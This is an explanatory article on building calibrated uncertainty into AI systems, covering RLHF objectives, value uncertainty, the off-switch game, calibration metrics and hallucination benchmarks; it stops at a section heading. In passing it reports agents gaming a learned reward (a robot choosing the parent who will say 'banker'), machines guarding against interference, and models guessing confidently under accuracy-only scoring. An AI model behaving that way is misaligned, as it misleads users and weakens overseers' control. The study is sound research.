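# Building calibrated uncertainty into AI systems trained on a fixed objective

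## Background: fixed objectives, two kinds of uncertainty, and when uncertainty changes behaviour

Training a machine-learning system usually means searching for the settings that make one number, the objective function, as large or as small as possible. For a chess program, that number might be the share of games won; for a speech recogniser, the count of wrongly transcribed words; for a chatbot, a score of how good its answers are. Training adjusts the system's policy, its rule for choosing outputs or actions, until the number stops improving. Engineers choose the objective before training begins, and ordinary training does not account for the possibility that they may have chosen badly.

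A system trained on a fixed objective can be more confident than its evidence allows in two ways. It can state falsehoods confidently, and it can keep pursuing the score it was given well after this stops helping anyone. In outline, the remedy for both is to match the system's confidence to the evidence, about both facts and the objective, and to make its behaviour respond to any remaining doubt. Changing the behaviour is harder, because an agent can be very uncertain about its objective and still act exactly as if it were certain.

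### Where a language model's objective comes from

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets round this by learning the objective from people's judgements, and Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual pipeline. A language model first learns to predict text and then to imitate good answers that people have written. Next, annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns from these picks to give any prompt x and answer y a score r(x, y). The standard assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

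P(y₁ beats y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

A one-point lead means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a three-point lead means 95%. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities, and the absolute level of a learned reward has no meaning.

In the last stage the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the policy towards answers that score well. The score is a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for the true reward, which is what people actually want. A policy left free to chase the proxy tends to drift towards strange answers that the reward model overrates. Engineers therefore charge the policy for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, normally the model as it stood before this stage. The training objective becomes

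maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the answers that the policy π itself produces. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part. The weight β sets the price of parting.

This problem has an exact solution:

π⋆(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting π⋆ into the objective for a given prompt gives β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π⋆). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when π equals π⋆. So the best policy is the old policy reweighted by the exponential of reward over β.

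When β is small, the exponential turns a mild and possibly mistaken preference among annotators into near-certainty in the trained policy's behaviour. Suppose the reference policy produces two answers equally often, and their scores differ by one point. At β = 1, the trained policy produces the higher-scoring answer 2.7 times as often as the other, which matches the annotators' odds of preferring it. At β = 0.1, it produces that answer about 22,000 times as often.

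Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, engineers can drop the reward model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives the policy a reward of 1 for an output that passes the check and 0 for one that fails. Liu and colleagues regard it as a complement to RLHF because its signal is much less noisy than human preference but captures a narrow idea of quality and may seldom be positive on hard problems. RLVR also rewards a lucky guess as much as a sound derivation.

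### Doubt about the world

Researchers commonly sort uncertainty about facts into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty is variation that would remain however much data one had, while epistemic uncertainty is doubt that more information could remove. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with a coin flip and the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may give even odds in both cases, but a dictionary would resolve only the question about the word. The difference may be irrelevant if that person has to bet at once, but it matters when they can wait, decline or look something up. This is one reason to want a system that can tell the two kinds apart.

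The line between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that a coin toss is chance to an onlooker, but someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result with better than even odds. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) makes the same point about measurement, where a richer model can sometimes find structure in what another model treats as noise.

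A more serious problem lies in the textbook phrase "reducible with more data". *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that the phrase conflicts with the standard way of measuring epistemic uncertainty. In its counterexample, a learner has to predict labels in two regions. In region 0, every label is a fresh coin flip. In region 1, every label is the same, fixed in advance by a single hidden coin flip. All the training data come from region 0, so the learner has one full bit of uncertainty about the label in region 1. All of it is epistemic, because anyone who had seen the hidden coin would know the label. Yet a million more training examples from region 0 would not reduce this uncertainty, while one example from region 1 would remove it.

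Young therefore splits epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data would remove and a part that only data from elsewhere would remove. There is no sharp line between the extreme case and ordinary ones. If a small share η of the training data comes from region 1, the uncertainty does eventually shrink, but the number of examples needed grows in proportion to 1/η.

Reward models look vulnerable to this problem. Annotators compare the kinds of answers the old policy wrote, while training pushes the new policy towards other kinds. If Young's argument carries over, collecting more comparisons of the old kinds might do little to reduce uncertainty about the new ones.

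### Calibration, and certainty about the wrong goal

A forecaster is calibrated if about 70% of the claims they make with 70% confidence turn out to be true, and likewise at every other confidence level. Formally, P(claim is true | stated confidence is p) = p. Calibration can only be tested on claims that someone can later mark true or false.

Calibration tests a system's forecasts, not its objective, so a well-calibrated system can still pursue the wrong thing. Suppose a recommender picks social media posts to maximise clicks, and when it puts the chance of a click at 30%, people click 30% of the time. Its forecasts are calibrated, but they don't show whether users, on reflection, want a feed chosen for clicks. If the recommendations also made users' tastes more predictable, forecasting clicks would become easier.

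A system trained on a fixed objective lacks value uncertainty, which is doubt about what objective it ought to pursue. In the simplest case, this uncertainty is a list of candidate reward functions with a probability for each. Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows how to compute these probabilities from an expert's behaviour, treating each action as evidence about the reward the expert is maximising. The candidates can also be more abstract. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, the agent divides its credence among rival ethical theories.

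### Russell's criticism of the standard model

The best-known case for building in value uncertainty comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. His *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* describes a "standard model" that AI shares with economics, statistics and control theory, in which people specify an objective and the machine finds the actions that best achieve it. Russell argues that outside artificial settings such as chess, people can very rarely specify their objectives completely and correctly. The usual illustration is King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. A more capable machine makes the problem worse, because it pursues the faulty objective more effectively and has reason to guard against interference.

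Russell also uses the clicks example, but he makes a stronger claim. He says recommendation algorithms learn to manipulate users into clicking more predictably, which may be feeding polarisation. In the essay, he supports this with a magazine article he co-wrote, so the example is better as an illustration than as a finding.

In the 1980s AI researchers gave up the idea that a machine could know the state of the world for certain, and they adopted probability. Russell finds it odd that most of them still treated the objective as certain, even in problems such as recommending medical treatment, where the preferences of patients, relatives and doctors differ from case to case and nobody knows them at the outset. His alternative rests on three principles. The machine's only aim is to realise human preferences; at first it is uncertain what these are; and the ultimate source of evidence about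 them is human behaviour. In formal versions, called assistance games, a person knows the reward and a machine must learn it while helping.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised Russell's book *Human Compatible* for a newsletter, accepted the change of concept but doubted that it was enough. The proposal needs a model of how behaviour reflects preference, which looks extremely hard to get completely right. A trained system may also fail to pursue the objective its designers intended, however well they framed it. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, the philosopher Sven Neth (2025) grants for the sake of argument that one can model AI agents as following decision rules, but notes that nothing in the transformer, the design behind current language models, obviously corresponds to such a rule. Results about ideal agents are therefore a guide to what a design ought to achieve rather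 than a description of what a trained network already does.

### Why doubt about the reward can make no difference

Adding value uncertainty to an agent may change nothing whatever in its behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir give the proof. Fix a policy. Together with the workings of the world, the policy determines how often the agent will find itself in each situation, with later visits counting for less. Call that list of frequencies w. The value of the policy under a reward function R is the sum of w times R over all situations, which is linear in R. Averaging over the candidate rewards therefore gives

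E[w · R] = w · E[R]

and the policy that maximises the left side also maximises the right. An agent that is unsure among a thousand reward functions, and wants the highest expected reward, behaves exactly like an agent that is certain of their average. The same holds with a KL penalty, since the penalty does not contain the reward.

Averaging across ethical theories requires a common unit. If one theory counts lives and another counts broken promises, someone has to set an exchange rate between them before averaging. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* treats this as one of the unsolved technical complications.

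The effect of uncertainty also depends on which quantity is averaged. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) examines a natural-looking Bayesian derivation that averages exp(r/β), the quantity in the optimal policy, instead of r. The effective reward is then β log E[exp(r/β)], which is never below the mean and rises with uncertainty. For a normal distribution with variance σ², the bonus is σ²/(2β). An act with a reward of 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise has a mean reward of 2, but at β = 5 this formula values it at 7.5. An engineer who used this formula to make a system account for its uncertainty could therefore build one that favours acts because their rewards are uncertain.

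### When it does make a difference

The proof assumes that the agent will never learn more about the reward. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses machines that accept being switched off, and its analysis relies on the agent being able to learn more. Russell also argues in his essay that the averaging step is invalid once further evidence is possible.

A small example shows the size of the effect. An agent can choose a safe act, which has a utility of 1 whatever people want, or a risky act, which has a utility of 10 if one hypothesis about what they want is right (probability 0.6) and −10 if the other is (probability 0.4). The agent can also ask a person which hypothesis is right before choosing, which lowers its utility by 0.5.

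| Choice | Payoff if the first hypothesis holds (0.6) | Payoff if the second holds (0.4) | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe act | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Risky act | 10 | −10 | 2 | −10 |
| Ask, then choose | 9.5 | 0.5 | 5.9 | 0.5 |

Without the option of asking, an agent that maximises expected reward takes the risky act, because its expected reward is 2 and the safe act's is 1, even though the risky act has a 40% chance of doing harm. If the agent can ask, it does so, then takes the risky act after a favourable answer and the safe act after an unfavourable one. Its expected reward is then 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 − 0.5 = 5.9. Asking would remain the best choice as long as it reduced the reward by less than 4.4. With the reduction at 0.5, asking is best even if the person is sometimes wrong, until the error rate reaches about 40%.

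The general principle is a theorem of the statistician I. J. Good from 1967, which Neth sets out as follows, with e standing for the possible pieces of evidence and a for the available acts:

Σₑ p(e) · maxₐ E[U(a) | e] ≥ maxₐ E[U(a)]

Free information never lowers an agent's expected utility, because the agent can always ignore it and make the choice it would have made without it. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a four-line proof that applies the same reasoning to whole policies when the reward is unknown.

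Good's theorem assumes that learning doesn't change the options or the utilities, and an agent learning about values can violate this assumption. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) describes a robot that does not know whether its correct career is banker, where collecting money earns a reward of 10, or doctor, where fetching a stethoscope earns 1. It can ask either its mother or its father, and each step reduces its reward by 0.1. If the two parents would answer differently, the robot can raise its score by asking whichever parent will say "banker", so asking no longer measures which career is correct.

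Uncertainty can also change behaviour when an agent is averse to risk. An agent that judges each act by its worst case takes the safe act in the table, because 1 is better than −10. *Learning to Be Cautious* applies a less extreme version of this rule to trained systems. Its algorithm trains an ensemble of neural networks to estimate the reward, treats their disagreement as uncertainty, and builds a policy that is robust to the ensemble's unfavourable reward estimates. The resulting policies behaved cautiously in every test task without task-specific safety tuning.

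However, caution can stop an agent from seeking useful information. The worst-case agent in the table does not ask, because the worst case of asking is 0.5. It settles for 1 and never finds out that 10 was probably available. Neth notes that under some decision theories that give extra weight to bad outcomes, an agent will turn down even free information, because evidence can mislead.

Uncertainty also matters when the agent's search favours options whose value is overestimated. The averaging argument assumes that 2 is the mean, given everything known about the risky act. A reward model gives only an estimate, the true value plus some error. The errors may roughly cancel over the comparisons that annotators made, but as Liu and colleagues explain, training concentrates on the highest-scoring answers instead of sampling evenly, and those answers are disproportionately ones the model has overestimated.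 An ideal Bayesian agent with the right prior would already have lowered such scores, but a network fitted to pairwise comparisons outputs the score without this correction, and the policy optimises against it.

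## Measuring whether stated confidence is right

Correcting a network's overconfidence requires measuring it first. On factual questions, that takes the model's answer, a number for its confidence in that answer, and an answer key. A language model has no single confidence value, which makes the number harder to get.

### Where the number comes from

Of the ways to get a confidence score from a language model, averaging its token probabilities takes the least computation. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and already computes a probability for each, so averaging them over the answer adds almost no work. However, the score measures how likely the model was to write that particular string, not how likely the claim is to be true. If the model is about equally likely to write "Britain" or "the UK", each gets a middling probability, even though the model may name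 that country almost every time.

Another option is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. That number is also generated text, and the wording of the request can change it. In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this on GSM8k, a set of simple mathematics problems. OpenAI's o3 model got 97% of the problems right but stated an average confidence of only 84%, and its calibration error was 24 points. The researchers then also asked the model to explain its confidence score. It still gave no explanation, and its accuracy stayed the same, but its calibration error fell to 9 points.

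Repeated sampling estimates a model's confidence without asking it to state a number. Engineers ask the model the same question many times and use the share of answers that agree as the confidence. This measures how stable the answer is, so it is good at exposing intermittent errors, which are common even in strong models. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts, grouped into families of four, in *Humanity's First Exam*. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across a family. Errors that fell at random would produce roughly the same drop, since 0.97⁴ is about 0.89.

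Agreement between repeated answers doesn't reveal a mistake that a model makes every time. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes ten weeks in which the British fact-checking charity asked leading chatbots the same questions every day. The chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, and one that repeated the same outdated figure every day would be rated perfectly confident if confidence were measured by agreement. Sampling also takes a lot of computation, which Han and colleagues put at 100 times that of a single pass on hard reasoning questions.

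A probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text, to predict whether the model's answer is right. The result shows how much information about correctness a simple formula can extract from the activations, whether or not that information affects what the model writes. Training a probe requires answers already marked right or wrong. A variant that takes more computation trains a second language model to make the same prediction.

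### Scoring the number

Suppose a model has answered N questions. Answer i has confidence qᵢ, and aᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A reliability diagram sorts the answers into bins by confidence and plots the share that are right in each bin against the bin's average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points fall below it. Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into the average distance from the diagonal, weighting each bin Bₘ by its size:

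ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Suppose a model answers 200 questions. It gives 100 of the answers at 90% confidence, and 70 of those are right, so that bin has a gap of 0.2 between confidence and accuracy. It gives the other 100 at 30% confidence, and 30 are right, so that bin has no gap. Each bin holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of the two gaps, 0.1.

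A model can have an ECE of zero even if its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If this model had stated 50% confidence for every answer, which is its average accuracy, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to check. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random confidences give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1. But AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so a model that stated 99% for every right answer and 98% for every wrong one would also score 1.

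The Brier score responds to both faults. It is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome, so lower is better:

Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (qᵢ − aᵢ)²

It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster does best on average by reporting its real belief. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected penalty for stating q is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest at q = p. When all the answers in a group k share one confidence qₖ, the score splits exactly:

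Brier = Σₖ (nₖ/N)(qₖ − oₖ)² − Σₖ (nₖ/N)(oₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

Here nₖ is the number of answers in group k, oₖ is the share of them that are right, and ō is the share of all answers that are right. The first sum is the calibration penalty. The second is the credit for discrimination, which grows as the groups' accuracies move further from the overall accuracy. The last term depends only on overall accuracy. For the 200 answers, the three terms give 0.02 − 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.23.

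| Confidence stated on the same 200 answers | ECE | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on one half, 30% on the other | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| 70% on one half, 30% on the other | 0 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| 50% on all | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 100% on all | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The Brier score ranks these four sensibly, but it misleads when models differ in accuracy. A model that is right 5% of the time and always gives 5% as its confidence scores 0.05, better than every row in the table. Reporting accuracy, ECE, AUROC and the Brier score together is therefore safest.

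*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) provides a good case for doing so. The researchers used RLVR to train a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. In two thirds of the examples, they had removed at least one of the paragraphs needed. The trained model answered 63% of the test questions correctly. The researchers then obtained confidences for its answers in several ways.

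| Source of confidence | AUROC | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number stated by the model | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Average token probability of the answer | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Linear probe on the last layer | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Second network trained to predict correctness | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.22 |

The figures for the stated number are exactly those of a model that says 100% every time, since 1 − 0.63 = 0.37. Token probabilities have the best AUROC and almost the worst ECE. Damani and colleagues explain that the model usually commits to an answer while reasoning, which inflates the probabilities when it writes the answer out. The probabilities still help rank answers by how likely they are to be correct, so using some marked answers to rescale them might make them useful. The probe's Brier score is slightly worse than the 0.23 that always saying 63% would give, although its ECE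 looks respectable.

### Scores that allow "I don't know"

Many users would rather have a model decline to answer than attach a percentage. A test of this needs a score that penalises wrong answers and leaves abstentions alone. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs c and an abstention earns 0, answering pays when p − c(1 − p) > 0, that is, when

p > c / (1 + c)

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, sets c at 1, so answering raises the expected score when confidence is above 50%. The net score runs from −100 to 100, and zero means as many wrong answers as right ones. If the model in the worked example answered everything, it would score 0. If it declined whenever its confidence was below 50%, it would have 70 right answers, 30 wrong answers and 100 abstentions, for a net score of 20. It would get the same score if it said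 70% instead of 90%, because this kind of test checks only whether confidence is above or below the threshold.

The same benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, which is wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct (wrong, partial or not attempted). In the example, that is 30/130, or 23%. A model can get a low rate by declining to answer nearly every question. In an earlier 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

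### How the figures go wrong

Averaging within a bin can hide errors. Suppose half the answers in a bin have a stated confidence of 81% and are right 71% of the time, while the other half have 89% and are right 99% of the time. Both halves are off by ten points, but the bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 85%, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE. Narrower bins would reveal the problem, but they hold fewer answers and are noisier. Han and colleagues use the usual approximation for the margin of error, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With 70 right out of 100, the margin is 9 points either way; with 7 out of 10, it is 28 points. Because ECE adds up absolute gaps, the noise in different bins doesn't cancel out. A perfectly calibrated model with ten answers in its 70% bin would show an average gap there of about 11 points.

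A faulty answer key does more damage, and it mostly makes models look overconfident. The usual example is *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 very hard questions written by subject experts. Its encyclopaedia article cites a July 2025 investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse, which suggested that around 30% of the answers to its text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. If 30% of a key is wrong at random, a model that is right on 90% of its 90%-confidence answers will be marked right on only about 63% of them. The diagram would show a false gap of 27 points. The benchmark's owners have since released cleaned versions of the question set.

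### Reward models make forecasts too

The same metrics apply to the preference probabilities that a reward model's scores imply under the Bradley–Terry formula. To test these probabilities, engineers take comparisons that the model has not trained on, note the probability for the higher-scoring answer, and check how often annotators picked that answer. When an answer scores one point higher than the other, annotators should have picked it 73% of the time.

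Calibration matters here because training depends on the size of the reward model's scores as well as their order. Doubling every score would leave the model's preferred answers, accuracy and AUROC unchanged, but a prediction of 73% would become 88%. The best policy under a KL penalty depends on r/β, so doubling the scores has the same effect on it as halving β. An overconfident reward model therefore moves the policy further from its starting point than the annotators' choices justify.

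A good result on this test shows only that the model predicts annotators well on the kinds of answers in the test set, and annotators can share a bias.

### Frontier models in late 2026

AA-Omniscience v1.1 tests each model once on 3,000 questions, without tools, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The questions cover business, law, health, software, the sciences and the humanities. The table combines the company's current ranking with figures from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published on 28 October. Entries marked "about" are calculated from the published figures, and the words in brackets are reasoning-effort settings.

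| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | about 12% | about 9% | about 57% | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | about 5% | about 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | about 17% | about 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | about 2% | about 50% | 4% | 46 |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads because it has the highest accuracy. On questions it can't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer rather than declining more than half the time. Google's Gemini 4 models are less accurate and decline far more readily. OpenAI's models are closer to Anthropic's in how readily they decline. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), dated 17 November, gives hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra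 was second only to Fable 5.2 in accuracy. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had a hallucination rate of 50% in October.

Which habit is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. In the net score, one right answer cancels one wrong one, and Fable 5.2 scores well above Carbon. Carbon would do better if a wrong answer did more than about three times as much harm as a right answer did good.

Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers overall, because it has fewer gaps in its knowledge to guess at. A high hallucination rate also doesn't prove that a model is miscalibrated. When Fable 5.2 gives an answer that is plainly right or wrong, it is right about 87% of the time, so it would be calibrated on average if it stated 87% confidence in each of those answers.

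Rates from different versions of the test are hard to compare. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a rate of 15% for Argon on 30 September, but a month later the rate was 4%. Artificial Analysis (2026) explains that in between, the company removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and revised those that were ambiguous or wrong. Net scores changed less, by two points on average, so the long-run improvement is real. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that when the test first appeared, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13.

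On the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, models state a percentage confidence with every answer. The leaderboard reports root-mean-square calibration error, which squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them, so large gaps count for more than they do in ECE. When the benchmark appeared in early 2025, models had errors above 80 points and accuracy below 10%. By late 2026 the most accurate model was right 54.8% of the time with an error of 39 points, and most of the other leading entries had errors between 38 and 57.

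Much of that fall may come from more accurate answers, with no change in stated confidence. A model that always states 93% confidence has an error of 85 points when it is right 8% of the time, and 38 points when it is right 55% of the time. The second-placed model seems to be an exception. Its accuracy is almost the same as the third-placed model's, 46.5% compared with 46.4%, but its error is 20 points compared with 51. This kind of error can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so the second-placed model's average stated confidence is at most about 67%.

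A model that states lower confidence does not necessarily know which of its answers are wrong. On this benchmark, o3 had an error of 34, compared with 83 for an earlier model, o1. But when Han and colleagues replaced o3's stated confidences with random numbers between 0 and 100 in 2025, the error rose only to 36. The reliability diagram for o3 also showed no clear relation between confidence and accuracy.

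## Why paying only for correct answers teaches a model to guess

Language models tend to be well calibrated early in training and less so later. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in text, and its loss is lowest on average when its probabilities match how often each token actually comes next. The rewards in later stages usually don't encourage this match.

### How next-word prediction produces calibration

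The pretraining loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. This log loss is a proper scoring rule. If an event has probability p and a forecaster states q, the average loss is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

which is smallest at q = p. If 70% of texts that begin a certain way continue with "yes", a model minimises its loss by giving "yes" a probability of 70%.

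An answer to an open question can run to many tokens, and there are many ways to word it. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain why calibration can extend from tokens to the meaning of whole answers. They sample many answers to a question, group them by meaning, and take the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. Suppose that on questions where this share is 70%, the largest group is right only 60% of the time. Multiplying the probability of every answer in that group by 0.64 and rescaling would bring the share down to 60%. The average loss would fall by

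0.6 log(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.02

per question. Pretraining is a search for lower loss, so it should find an improvement this simple and close the gap.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They assume, with partial theoretical support, that pretraining finds every easily learned adjustment. An adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can predict the distribution of its answers before it writes the first word. That is plausible for "What is the capital of France?" but not for a long calculation, where the model has to work through the steps before it can predict its answer.

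The researchers tested these predictions in more than 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics, sampling 50 answers to each question. Nearly all the base models, which have had only pretraining, were well calibrated when they answered directly, and small models did about as well as large ones. When base models reasoned step by step through mathematics problems, they became underconfident. On simple problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but many samples gave a different one.

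These results concern how often a model gives an answer, and they don't show that a base model can state its confidence as a number. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that pretrained models are overconfident when they state their confidence this way.

### The same model before and after

The best-known evidence that later training harms calibration comes from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. OpenAI compared the model's probabilities for the options in multiple-choice questions with how often those options were correct. In the plots, which Kalai and Vempala (2024) reprint in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, the expected calibration error rises from 0.007 before reinforcement learning to 0.074 after it.

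More recent comparisons suggest that calibration depends on the type of training. Nakkiran and colleagues tested three versions of the open model Mistral-7B. The base version and a version further trained to imitate example answers were both fairly well calibrated. A third version, which had then also gone through direct preference optimisation (DPO), was clearly miscalibrated. DPO trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The results fit the theory, since imitation training uses log loss and DPO does not. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also found that DPO had the worst calibration in its comparison.

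In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) instead measured stated confidence. They applied RLHF with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral-7B already trained on example answers. Accuracy generally improved, but calibration error rose and stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well.

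Later training doesn't always produce overconfidence. In Nakkiran and colleagues' tests, instruction-trained models were underconfident on simple mathematics problems when they reasoned step by step, though overconfident on harder ones. Newer models can also be better calibrated than older ones. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), answers that GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, compared with only 55% for GPT-3.5's answers at a similar probability. Because these are two different models, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any training stage.

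*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that standard training will keep degrading calibration as long as developers optimise accuracy without measuring calibration. At least four mechanisms could cause this, and they need different remedies.

### Guessing costs nothing

Suppose a model takes a test of 100 questions. It is certain of 60 answers, and its best guess on each of the other 40 has a 30% chance of being right. If it answers every question, it will get 72 right and 28 wrong on average. If it answers "I don't know" to the 40 hard questions, it will get 60 right and none wrong. Guessing therefore gives the model higher accuracy, which is the usual headline figure.

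Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that if a grader gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know", then any answer with some chance of being right, however small, has a higher expected score than declining.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten influential benchmarks, nine of which gave no credit for "I don't know". These nine included SWE-bench, in which models fix faults in software, and the main accuracy score of Humanity's Last Exam. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, an answer that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair answer with problems such as invented facts gets 5 or 6, so a partly invented answer may score higher than an honest "I don't know". The survey dates from mid-2025, and AA-Omniscience,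 which penalises wrong answers, has appeared since.

The same team published a revised version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), with new experiments on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. One experiment compares two OpenAI models, first on the questions alone, then with an added instruction to make their best guess because only correct answers earn credit. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.

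| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | −54.9 |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | −59.1 |

On the plain questions, o4-mini has the higher accuracy but gives more than three times as many wrong answers. When both models guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly ahead, so its lower accuracy on the plain questions came from declining to answer, not from knowing less. Guessing raised GPT-5-mini's share of right answers by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 55.9. The extra guesses were right only about 9% of the time, so declining was sensible unless wrong answers did almost no harm.

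Another experiment tested a simple safeguard on four leading models of early 2026. Each model answered a question twice, judged whether the two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they didn't. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, but its net score rose from 5 to 28. Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 also lost accuracy and gained net score. Without the safeguard, all four models were overconfident even when the question included the penalty for a mistake. When that penalty was three or nine times the reward for a right answer, each model ended with a negative score and would have done better by declining every question.

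The safeguard experiment shows why a developer who cares about accuracy rankings might reject a useful change. It doesn't show that rankings made existing models guess, which would require evidence about how companies train and select them. The pressure can also be resisted, since GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63% of the plain questions, though this lowered its accuracy somewhat.

In RLVR, the right-or-wrong grade is itself the training reward, so the pressure to guess does not depend on rankings. Suppose a policy initially declines half the time on questions where its only guess has a 30% chance of being right. With a KL penalty weight of β = 0.1, the best policy would multiply the odds of guessing rather than declining by exp(0.3/0.1), or about 20, so after training it would decline only about 5% of the time.

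If a model has to state its confidence as a percentage with each answer, a right-or-wrong reward is the same whatever percentage it gives. The reward therefore does not push the percentage towards 100%, but it also does not correct a model that already gives 100%. Tan and colleagues still place this reward at the overconfident end of a spectrum, because it is the limit of a series of rewards whose penalties for overconfidence get weaker and weaker. Damani and colleagues used such a reward to train the model whose stated confidence was no better than giving 100% every time.

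### Reward sharpens probabilities

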